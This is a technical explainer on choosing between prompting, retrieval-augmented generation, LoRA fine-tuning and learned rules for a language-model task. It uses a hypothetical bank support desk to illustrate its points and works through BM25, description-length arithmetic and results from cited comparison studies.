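# Choosing between prompting, retrieval, fine-tuning and learned rules for a language model task

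## The four methods and how each one changes a model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it at great cost on a huge, general body of writing, and lawyers, programmers and schoolchildren then all use the same model. Adaptation means making that general model do better on one particular task, and four methods are common. Prompting means writing a better prompt, the text that goes to the model with each question. Retrieval uses a search system to find relevant text for each question and add it to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on data from the task. Learned rules are explicit written rules that someone derives from data and then applies. The best method for a task depends largely on where each method puts the new information.

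### Weights, tokens and context

A model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. To answer, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

That computation uses only the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) reports that well-known models have billions of weights and the largest have more than a trillion. The context is all the text the model receives when it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and the question. Reading a context doesn't change the weights, so a model that uses a price list to answer one customer won't have it for the next unless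 someone supplies it again.

An adaptation generally has to change either the weights or the context, but there are exceptions. Activation steering, which *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) lists beside the better-known methods, edits the numbers passing through the model during computation, and some written rules run as ordinary code without a language model.

### A support desk with three needs

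An imaginary bank uses a language model to sort support messages and draft replies. Customers ask what a transfer abroad costs. The bank changed that fee last month, after the model's training ended, so the model's weights don't contain the current fee.

Staff also file every message under one of 77 internal codes, whose names only partly show which messages belong under them. For example, staff file a message saying a transfer "is still pending" under one code and a message saying it "has not arrived" under another. New staff learn the difference from their colleagues. This is a dataset-specific mapping, meaning a stable link from inputs to labels that holds in one dataset and that nobody has fully written down.

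Some disputes have to go to a human specialist, for example when the sum exceeds 500 euros or the customer reports a payment they did not make. A decision rule is a short statement of conditions like these that settles the answer for many inputs.

### Prompting

Prompting changes only the context. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples, and a many-shot prompt adds hundreds or thousands. The bank could put the fee, the list of codes and the escalation conditions in the prompt, along with some messages that staff have already filed.

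*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how solved examples in a prompt affect the answer. If C is the string of examples, x the new input and y the output, the model assigns each output token the probability P(yₜ | C, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). Changing C changes these probabilities but not the model's weights. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on one sentiment-labelling task with five random sets of examples, and accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%.

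### Two different things called RAG

Retrieval also adds text to the model's context, but selects that text separately for each question. In document retrieval, the text comes from a collection such as manuals, price lists or case files.

Retrieval usually begins before any question arrives. A program splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts of similar meaning have similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too. The system ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the question's and places the best few in the context beside the question, and the language model answers. Some systems instead rank passages by shared words and give rare words more credit; *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for both methods. The language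 model has no part in this search, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out. In the newer "agentic" form, an AI agent decides what to look up.

The name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained the question encoder and the answering model together, so the original RAG included a good deal of fine-tuning. Later systems mostly dropped that step. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, describe a simpler version that uses a ready-made embedding model to find passages and adds them to the question. In both versions, the facts sit in a store that people can inspect and replace, so when the transfer fee changes, the bank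 edits one page and the next answer can use the new figure. The weak point is the search, because if it returns the wrong passage, such as last year's price list, the model will quote it faithfully, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns.

Example retrieval uses the same search method to find solved examples similar to the new input and adds them to the prompt. For the support desk, these would be past messages with the codes that staff chose. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with 100 factual questions. Exact-match accuracy was 46% when the prompt held the ten solved questions closest to the new one and 31% when it held the ten farthest away.

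A retrieved document can contain the answer, while a retrieved example contains the answer to a different input and helps only if similar inputs have similar answers or if the example shows the expected form. Many authors call both "RAG". In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) test a "RAG" condition that retrieves five solved examples from a pool of up to 300, and no documents. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) uses the clearer label "Example-RAG". In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) retrieve accident reports that experts have already annotated, and state that these illustrate the task and supply no evidence about the accident in question.

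The term "RAG" can mislead a reader looking for advice because it covers retrieving both examples and facts. In OpenAI's developer guide *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, a GPT-4 model fine-tuned to correct Icelandic sentences scored 87 out of 100 on a text-similarity measure, and adding "RAG" lowered the score to 83. In that test, the search added other corrected sentences as examples. The drop is evidence about adding example retrieval to a fine-tuned model from 2023, and has no bearing on whether a bank should let its model look up a fee.

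### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning changes the weights. In its most common form the training data are pairs of an input x and a desired output y, here a customer's message and the code that staff gave it. For each pair the training program computes a loss:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the desired output, and P is the probability that the model currently gives that token after the input and the earlier output tokens. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss, and repeats this over the dataset. If the correct code is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

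Fine-tuning can learn from consistent pairs of messages and codes without any explanation of why each message belongs under its code, so it looks like the natural tool for a mapping that nobody has written down. But nobody can read the mapping it learns, because it is spread over a great many of the model's weights. A bank that splits one code into two also has to collect new pairs and train again.

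Ovadia and colleagues distinguish this supervised form from unsupervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each next token in plain documents. A bank that wanted to store its transfer fee in the model's weights could train the model on its price list this way.

Updating every weight, or full fine-tuning, takes a lot of hardware. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory per billion weights, which comes to about 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a matrix W and trains the product of two thin matrices beside it:

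W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the developer picks. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, LoRA trains 4,096 × 16 numbers in B and 16 × 4,096 in A, together 131,072, or 1/128 of the full count. B starts at zero, so BA is zero as well and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. (Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, so that a change of rank does not force them to retune everything else.)

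After training, the developer can add BA into W, so that the model runs as fast as before, or store B and A separately and swap them for each task. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix at rank 4 in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. This shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A low-rank update, as in LoRA, cannot make every change that a full update can. The resulting loss of accuracy seems to depend a good deal on how carefully people train the model. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a matched pair of small models, each with 400 million weights, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. With conventional learning rates (the size of each training step), full fine-tuning beat rank-16 LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points when the models trained on the label alone. For the encoder, which reads text but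 does not generate it, the gap closed once they chose the learning rates for both methods by the same search. They did not run that search for the text-generating model, so the result may not carry over to it. Li and colleagues describe LoRA as the standard way to fine-tune large models, and "fine-tuning" in current work often means LoRA.

Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights, either directly, when the developer has published them, or through a paid service. Paid access has become harder to get. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new training jobs.

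### Learned rules

Learned rules are written instructions that a person or program derives from labelled data or recorded errors. Suppose the bank has no written rule for when to escalate a dispute, but has records of two thousand past disputes that show which ones went to a specialist. A language model can read a sample of these records and propose the sentence about 500 euros and unrecognised payments. Staff can check it against the rest of the records and correct it before anyone relies on it.

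*RuleChef* (2026) describes a system of this kind. It asks a language model to write a first set of rules from the training data. When the task has many labels, it sends a separate request for each label, with examples of that label and counter-examples from the others. It then shows the model the current rules with a sample of their errors and asks for repairs. The system calls the language model only while it is learning. Other systems still use a language model to answer requests, with the rules placed in its context. *RIMRULE* (2026), which concerns agents that operate software tools, stores its rules and retrieves only those relevant to the request, because adding all of them would be inefficient and noisy. Prompt optimisation, an automatic search for the instruction text that scores best on labelled data, can also produce learned rules.

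A learned rule in the context sits exactly where a hand-written instruction would. But it comes from the data, so it may contain a condition that nobody at the bank could have stated.

The other boundaries are not firm either. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) compares putting the same document in the context as plain text, in a short trained prefix that the model processes before the question, and in the weights through LoRA or full fine-tuning. A price list could go in any of these places. The kind of information doesn't determine where to put it, so the choice has to depend on how well each option works.

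### What common advice recommends

OpenAI's guide for developers gives the usual recommendation, which is to start with a prompt and at least 20 test questions, then study the failures. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or its knowledge is out of date, or the information is private, the guide recommends adding to the context, typically by retrieval. If the model's format, tone or reasoning is inconsistent, it recommends fine-tuning, starting with 50 or more examples. The guide compares retrieval to having the textbook in an exam, and fine-tuning to having attended class for six months. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that fine-tuning teaches a model how to reason and respond, while retrieval provides what to reason about. OpenAI's companion guide, *Model optimization*, lists classification among the uses best suited to supervised fine-tuning.

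For the support desk, this means document retrieval for the transfer fee, fine-tuning for the 77 codes, and a prompt instruction for the escalation rule. If nobody has written the escalation rule down, learned rules are the obvious next option, though the guides barely cover them. The decision table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* has columns for retrieval, fine-tuning, long context, and retrieval combined with fine-tuning, but none for learned rules.

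OpenAI adds that developers can combine the methods and need not try them in a fixed order. Matching methods to needs still rests on a claim about how models behave, which experiments could contradict. The claim would fail for the fee if a model trained on the price list answered as reliably as one reading it, and for the codes if putting a few hundred filed messages in the context worked as well as training on them. The escalation rule is harder to judge, since a strong model may already escalate sensibly on a one-line instruction. In that case there is little headroom (the gap between the score with a plain prompt and the best attainable score), and learned rules would add almost nothing.

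## Facts, mappings and rules: telling apart what a task needs

To choose the right method, a developer must first identify what the task needs. A missing fact, such as a transfer fee, is easy to recognise. The need is harder to identify when a support code's name only partly explains its meaning, or when nobody has put an escalation practice into words. Three quick tests help, and each requires little more than a prompt and a few dozen inputs with known answers.

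### A definition and a test for each need

A task lacks a fact when the answer depends on a particular statement that was not in the model's training data and that somebody can supply in writing. You can test for this by finding the right passage by hand, pasting it into the prompt and asking again. If the model was wrong without the passage and is right with it, the task lacked a fact. Finding the passage by hand keeps the search system out of the test, so if the model later gets the same questions wrong using document retrieval, the search is probably the cause. If the model is still wrong even with the correct passage, better documents won't help.

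A decision rule, such as the bank's conditions for escalating a dispute, should also work on inputs that nobody has seen yet. The test is therefore to have an expert write half a page of instructions and try them on labelled inputs that the expert did not consult while writing. If most of the errors disappear, the task needed a rule, which the instructions now provide.

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, ran a similar test on news reports, though with much more than half a page. Four small open models from 2023 and 2024 sorted what one political actor did to another into 15 categories. The expert codebook contains rules that the category names don't reveal. For example, announcing a hunger strike is labeled "threaten", carrying it out is "protest", and ending it is "yield". With the names alone, the models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.457 (a score from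 0 to 1 that counts rare categories as much as common ones). Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and worked examples and rules for easily confused categories raised it to 0.633.

The gain is real but removes only about a third of the shortfall, so the task fails the test. Yet an older system, which ran hand-written statements based on the same coding scheme through a fixed decision tree, scored 0.824. Much of the task evidently reduces to rules, and the four models applied them badly. Reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of their answers on a subset of 312 reports. So a failed rule test can mean that no short rule exists, or that this model doesn't follow the rule it has. Running the same half page on a stronger model is an easy way to find out which.

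A dataset-specific mapping, like the one behind the bank's 77 codes, is by definition not fully written down, so instructions alone should not be enough. The test compares the expert's instructions alone with the same instructions plus labelled examples, which can go either in the prompt or in training. If the examples help where the instructions did not, there is a mapping to learn, unless the score rose only because the examples showed the model what an answer should look like. Shuffling the labels among the examples controls for this, because shuffled examples still show the format but no longer show the mapping.

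Reading some of the errors also helps show what a task needs. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which audits codebooks in political science, gives three reasons why a model's label can differ from the reference label. The model may fail to apply a clear rule, the codebook may leave out the relevant distinction, or the reference label may itself be ambiguous or inconsistent with the coding materials. Unwritten mappings are found among the distinctions that a codebook leaves out. No method of adaptation can reliably predict inconsistent labels, and a model trained on them learns partly from noise.

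### Measuring how far a rule compresses the data

A task's description length can distinguish a rule from a mapping. It is the size, in bits, of the shortest complete statement of how the task's inputs determine its outputs. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) A task has a rule if this statement is short, and only a mapping if it is about as long as a list of all the answers.

Suppose the bank sells 200 products, each with its own code, and sends messages about each product to one of 12 queues. Years of reorganisation have left no pattern in which product goes where. Picking one queue out of 12 takes log₂(12), or about 3.585 bits, and the bank has to specify a queue for every product:

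200 × log₂(12) ≈ 717 bits

Nothing about one product helps with another, so a learner has to see every code. If each labelled message concerns a product drawn at random, with all 200 equally likely, the expected number of messages needed to see every code at least once is

200 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200) ≈ 1,176

The last few codes take the longest to appear. After 200 random messages, a learner has still not seen about 37% of the codes and can only guess at them. In practice some products are rarer than others, so seeing every code takes even longer.

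Suppose instead that the first digit of the code decides the queue. The rule then takes one sentence and at most ten digit-to-queue pairs, which can fill only ten of the twelve queues. Even if the pairs are arbitrary, they take 10 × log₂(12), or about 36 bits, to specify. If the digits are equally common, seeing each one at least once takes about 29 random messages on average. The rule also covers a 201st product that the bank launches next year, which the patternless table does not.

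Most real tasks fall between these two, and the same arithmetic still works. The total description is the rule plus its exceptions:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of the rule H, and L(D | H) is the length of the part of the data D that the rule doesn't explain. In the example, each exception has to name a product (log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits) and its queue (3.6 bits), which takes about 11.2 bits. A first-digit rule with 15 exceptions therefore takes roughly 204 bits, far less than the table. By this crude count, listing every product becomes shorter once there are 61 exceptions. *RIMRULE* uses a sum of this form to decide which of its learned rules to keep.

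In this definition, "no pattern" can only mean that no one has found one, because nobody can prove in general that a list has no shorter description. A mapping may therefore turn out to be a rule when someone looks at the data more carefully.

### Writing a mapping down

Once somebody writes out the patternless table, its 200 lines fit easily into a prompt, and a model that reads the line for product 4417 can answer correctly without having seen any labelled messages. By the first test, the bank now lacks a fact, and a few lines of ordinary code could look it up without a model. The table holds the same 717 bits as it did before it was written down.

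One version of the system in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) puts the complete table of ATT&CK identifiers and names into the prompt. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the techniques that computer attackers use, and each technique has an identifier, such as T1041 for "Exfiltration Over C2 Channel". The link between identifier and name is arbitrary, and models had been giving identifiers that did not match the names.

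Writing a mapping down works this well only when the inputs form a closed list. Nobody can list every message customers might send, so a lookup table cannot map them all to the bank's 77 support codes. At best, staff can describe each code in words, and the description may leave things out.

### Three hard cases

#### A label whose name misleads

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, describe a dataset of hateful social-media posts with six categories, including "Incitement to Violence". The annotators applied this label to posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible label, interpreted the name literally and gave the label to 85 test posts, compared with 150 in the reference data. The annotators' use of the label is a convention that its name does not reveal.

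The hate-speech labels behave as a mapping, even though a person can state one of their conventions in a sentence. Šuppa and Kopčan took sentences stating a convention, which a search over labelled data had produced, and added them to plain questions on a range of datasets. Scores rose by 2.5 points on average, against 14.4 points for the full set of questions that the search had optimised. The gain from adding sentences varied widely between datasets. Three such sentences added 9.6 points on tweets labelled for or against a claim, but made no reliable difference on the hate-speech posts. On those posts, the full search, which used 500 labelled training posts and a validation set, raised Jev from about 42 to about 61.

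Part of the trouble may be the category names. To test whether models follow a definition or the name above it, He and colleagues gave every definition a different category's name. Their models did poorly after the swap, but some of the old names remained elsewhere in the prompt, so we can't attribute the result to the names' familiar meanings alone. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* reports a similar swap for a codebook on party manifestos.

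#### A grammar book

Putting a grammar book in the context helps a model translate a language it barely knows. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) tests the book's explanations of the rules separately from its translated example sentences. Most or all of the gain came from the example sentences, and quality fell sharply without them. The small gain from the rest of the book correlated with how many of the test's words it contained. The same pattern held for Nepali and Guarani, which were already in the models' training data.

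So the book passed the fact test, but mainly because it supplied words and solved examples. The study covers models from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of the explanations. Its method is still worth copying when a long document helps, because removing the rules and the examples in turn shows which removal hurts performance.

#### A list of 737 attack techniques

Identifying which ATT&CK technique a sentence describes takes more than access to the catalogue, which is public and describes each technique in prose. Threat reports describe low-level actions and rarely name the technique, so the reader has to infer it, as Nguyen, Šrndić and Neth (2024) explain in *Noise Contrastive Estimation-based Matching Framework for Low-Resource Security Attack Pattern Recognition*. Their system compares a text with the written description of each technique, but it also trains on labelled examples.

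Šuppa and Kopčan gave Jev the names and descriptions of all 737 techniques and sub-techniques and measured how often its top choice was correct:

| Test set | Texts | Jev, descriptions only | Nguyen and colleagues' trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM | 725 | 44.0% | 77.0% |
| Procedures+ | 2,288 | 45.9% | 75.7% |
| Expert | 157 | 54.8% | 73.1% |

The comparison on the Expert set somewhat favours the trained system, because experts labelled that set by reviewing the system's own top 20 suggestions. But the gap of around 30 points on the other two sets is hard to explain away, so the descriptions are not enough.

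Supplying definitions still helps somewhat. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 2,076 sentences from real incident reports, with the list of 211 main techniques in every prompt. The best run scored a micro-F1 of 0.22, where 1 is perfect. When a search added the five most relevant definitions for each sentence, a 70-billion-weight model reached 0.32. The 0.22 came from a larger model with a different prompt, so retrieval may not explain the whole gain. The study's two human annotators, with the whole catalogue available and one round of relabelling, reached an agreement of 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement stayed below 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques they found.

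This task combines all of these needs. The identifiers can be looked up in a table, and the definitions are facts to supply. Deciding whether a sentence counts as an instance of a technique seems easier to teach with labelled examples than with prose, and may depend partly on individual judgement.

### Do a writing style and a fact differ in kind?

The usual advice is that fine-tuning is good at teaching a model how to behave and bad at teaching it facts. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) tested whether this difference is real.

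To test style, researchers rewrote 1,500 short chats in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and used LoRA to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, on each tone. A second model then matched sets of ten replies to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy. To test facts, they fine-tuned the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024, all later than its training data. It answered 11% of exam questions about the articles correctly.

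Zhao and colleagues point out that the two examples are connected by a series of small steps. A model could learn to write in British English, or as a British person would, or as an England footballer would, or as someone who believes that England won a certain World Cup, and in the last case it has learned a "fact". The two experiments also differed in several ways at once. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the tone task required about 5 bits of information, while the Wikipedia task required hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The training data for tone were questions and answers, like the test, whereas the facts came as articles.

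Zhao and colleagues therefore varied these things separately. They fine-tuned nearly 700 models on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts, which were numbers, categories or emotions. The facts concerned real things, invented things or a character for the model to play, and the training text took the form of articles, questions and answers, role-play or worked reasoning. Every fact got about 10,000 characters of training text, so that no format had more material than another. They then gave each model six kinds of test, keeping only questions that an untuned model answered correctly five times out of five with the information in its context, which is a strict form of the fact test.

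The subject of the information made no significant difference. Learning about a character to play was not notably easier than learning about a real plant or politician. Training on question-and-answer text worked much better than training on articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the training data grew in proportion. Models that could state a fact when asked directly often failed to use it in a chain of reasoning.

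It seems that fine-tuning can teach a model facts, but some suit it better than others. The bank's fee is a poor candidate because it appears as a number in a price list, while customers will ask about it in their own words. Filing messages is a good candidate because the training pairs look exactly like the job. Description length explains part of this difference, as with the 5-bit tone, but the format of the training text mattered even when the quantity stayed the same. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) adds that the context in which fine-tuning presents a fact affects how the model retrieves it later.

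None of this undermines the fact test. Every question in the grid was designed to be answerable from the model's context, so the grid could only test how close training could come to matching that. The grid included no decision rules, so its results apply only to the distinction between facts and behaviour.

### The same examples in the context and in the weights

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did include rules in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*. They directly compared information in the context ("activation memory") with information in the weights ("parametric memory"). Their tasks use invented words so that earlier training could not help. For instance, to compute "the brindlex of 42 and 27", a model has to work out from solved examples which operation "brindlex" stands for.

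The researchers tested four small models, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama-3.2-1B, on six tasks with 300 questions each. One task asked for a fact stated in the examples. Four asked the model to infer and apply a simple rule: a function of one number, a multiplication, a choice between inputs by comparison, and an addition or subtraction. The last asked the model to compare two numbers and then add or subtract depending on the result. Each question came with 50 examples. In one condition, the examples stayed in the context. In another, the researchers updated all the model's weights on the examples for 2 or 20 steps and then removed the examples. In a third, they updated the weights and kept the examples in the context.

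Accuracy on factual recall and on the combined task, after 20 training steps, was as follows:

| Model | Recall: context | Recall: weights | Recall: both | Combined task: context | Combined task: weights | Combined task: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.920 | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.570 | 0.660 | 0.323 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.847 | 0.603 | 0.030 | 0.887 |
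| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.037 | 0.193 | 0.810 | 0.457 | 0.937 |

Supplying facts in the context worked clearly better than training the models on them. Extending the training to 200 steps brought the smallest Qwen model only to 4.67%. Training on the facts also made the models worse at reading the same facts from the context. The Llama model declined most, from perfect recall to 19%.

On the four simple rule tasks, the weights beat the context in only 5 of 32 comparisons (four models, four tasks, two amounts of training), although the usual view is that they should win. The Llama model, the smallest of the four, accounted for 4 of those 5. On the task of choosing by comparison, the context won every time.

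Surprisingly, on the combined task, combining training with examples in the context beat either method alone for all four models and both amounts of training. An analysis of the smallest Qwen model offers a partial explanation. Neurons that Niu and colleagues linked to judging the condition were more active when the examples were in the context, and neurons they linked to the arithmetic were more active after training. Both groups were active when the two methods were used together.

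This strongly supports the fact test, but Niu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 50 examples. Zhao and colleagues gave each fact about 10,000 characters of text and did far better with small numbers of facts.

The study provides less evidence about written rules, because the models never received one. They had to infer every rule from examples, which makes these tasks mappings with a very short description. The combined task's rule fits in one sentence, but Niu and colleagues did not try giving the models that sentence. If that had worked, the models would not have needed to learn anything from examples or to use both kinds of memory. That is a good reason to run the half-page test before collecting any labelled data.

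## Missing facts: supplying source text when the question is asked

In the fact test, a person finds the right passage and pastes it into the prompt. A bank that answers thousands of messages a day needs software to do this, usually document retrieval. The quality of the answers depends on how often the search finds the right passage and what the model does when the search fails.

### From a document to an answer

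*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists four steps in document retrieval: splitting, retrieval, reranking and generation.

When source text is split into passages, a short passage may contain a fee but not the heading that shows which transfers it applies to, while a long passage mixes several subjects and is harder to match to a question. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000-token passages from Wikipedia articles, with an overlap of 300 tokens so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) used passages of at most 100 tokens and kept sentences whole where possible.

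A program then builds an index. For vector search, the index stores each passage's vector, which is a list of numbers. For word matching, it records which passages contain each word.

The standard formula for word matching, BM25, adds up a score for each word t in the question:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and k₁ and b are constants, often about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(t) gives rare words more weight. If n of the N passages contain the word, IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). If the bank has 10,000 passages, of which 2,000 contain "fee" and 4 contain "Liechtenstein", "fee" gets a weight of 1.61 and "Liechtenstein" gets 7.71. A passage that mentions Liechtenstein once therefore scores higher than a passage of the same length that mentions only fees, no matter how often.

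Vector search compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Search by meaning can match "What does it cost to send money to my sister in Oslo?" to a page headed "Charges for outgoing international payments", although they share no useful words. Word matching works better when the question contains an exact string, such as a product code.

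It is hard to predict which method will suit a question. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) reports that, in a code search test, BM25 beat vector search on 21% to 24% of queries, but neither trained classifiers nor language models could identify those queries better than chance. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes a single document on which BM25 led to 51.0% correct answers and vector search to 15.7%, which tuning raised to 35.3%. Many systems run both methods and merge the results, which is called hybrid search. An agent with both tools can also choose between them for each query, as *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) notes.

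The search keeps the k best passages. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, may then reorder them. Yang and colleagues retrieved 20 passages and kept 4 after reranking. The best k is hard to predict. Ovadia and colleagues tried one to five passages on college chemistry questions, with five solved examples in each prompt. Going from one passage to five lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 54% to 47% but raised Orca 2's from 39% to 47%.

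The prompt usually tells the model to answer only from the chosen passages. The same search can also fetch rules or procedures.

### What a failed search costs

A simple formula separates the errors of the search from those of the model:

accuracy = r × a(hit) + (1 − r) × a(miss)

Here r is the probability that the retrieved passages contain the answer, a(hit) is the model's accuracy when they do, and a(miss) is its accuracy when they don't. Suppose the bank's search finds the right passage for 85% of questions, and the model answers 90% of those correctly and 20% of the rest. Then:

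0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.795

The system gets 20.5% of questions wrong: 12% because the search fails and 8.5% because the model misreads the passage. Raising the search success rate r from 0.85 to 0.95 would increase accuracy by 7 percentage points, but even a perfect search would increase it only to 90%.

Some questions need two passages, such as one with the fee and another with the list of countries it covers. If the search finds each with probability 0.85, independently of the other, it finds both with probability 0.85², or 0.7225. If one passage alone is no better than none, accuracy falls to:

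0.7225 × 0.9 + 0.2775 × 0.2 ≈ 0.71

In practice, finding one passage is rarely independent of finding the other. If both passages use the same unusual words, the search will tend to find both or neither. The chance of finding both could be as high as 0.85, or as low as 0.70 if the search tends to miss them on different questions. Accuracy would then lie between 0.69 and 0.795.

The value of a(miss) depends on whether the model already knows the answer, guesses or declines. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) measured it by removing the necessary passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. On average, an agent using hybrid search declined to answer 76.7% of the time, answered wrongly 12.8% of the time and answered correctly about 10.5% of the time, with 3.8% correct on one dataset and 18% on another. A second agent, which searched with logical combinations of keywords, declined more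 often (82.8%) and gave fewer wrong answers (8.3%). The proposed explanation is that repeated failed keyword searches are a clear sign that the answer is absent, whereas hybrid search may still return passages on a related subject.

The formula counts a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad, but a customer who is told the wrong fee is worse off than one who has to ask a colleague. Related passages that don't contain the answer can also be worse than no passages. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites an earlier finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

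One remedy is to tell the model to say when the passages lack the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tests this on 12 models with up to 32 billion weights. Even with this instruction, they answered between 40% and 99.3% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some also declined up to 29.7% of the questions that the passages did answer, so the instruction can lower a(hit) as well as reduce wrong answers. These models were fairly small, and the best current ones may do better.

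### Retrieval compared with training on the same text

In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues ran an early comparison of retrieval and unsupervised fine-tuning, using three models with 7 billion weights each. They collected Wikipedia articles on events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training ended, and had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions from them. Guessing on these questions would score 25%. The models then either used retrieval or were fine-tuned on the articles. For some runs, GPT-4 also wrote ten paraphrases of each training passage.

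| Model | No help | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval scored much higher than further training, and combining the two scored lower than retrieval alone. But the test favored retrieval, because each question came from a single passage in the store, which made the right text easy to find. On older subjects such as anatomy and prehistory, which the models' original training had covered, retrieval still beat further training in 28 of 30 comparisons, though usually by a much smaller margin.

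Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, and added supervised fine-tuning. They tested models of the same generation on more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024, again with four options each.

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
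| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning performed much better, which seems to contradict the advice to look facts up. The training data explain a good part of the gap. Yang and colleagues split the event descriptions into 200-token pieces and had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each write two questions about every piece. They trained on the DeepSeek-R1 questions and tested on the GPT-4 ones, so the fine-tuned models had already practised on questions about the same events in the same four-option format. The models may also have learned patterns in machine-written questions that give away the right option, and the comparison can't distinguish this from knowing the events.

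Comparing retrieval with training on articles is fairer, since both start from plain text, and in that comparison retrieval scored about twice as high. The winning method trained on questions and answers, so a bank using it would have to write several of them about every new fee and train again whenever a fee changed.

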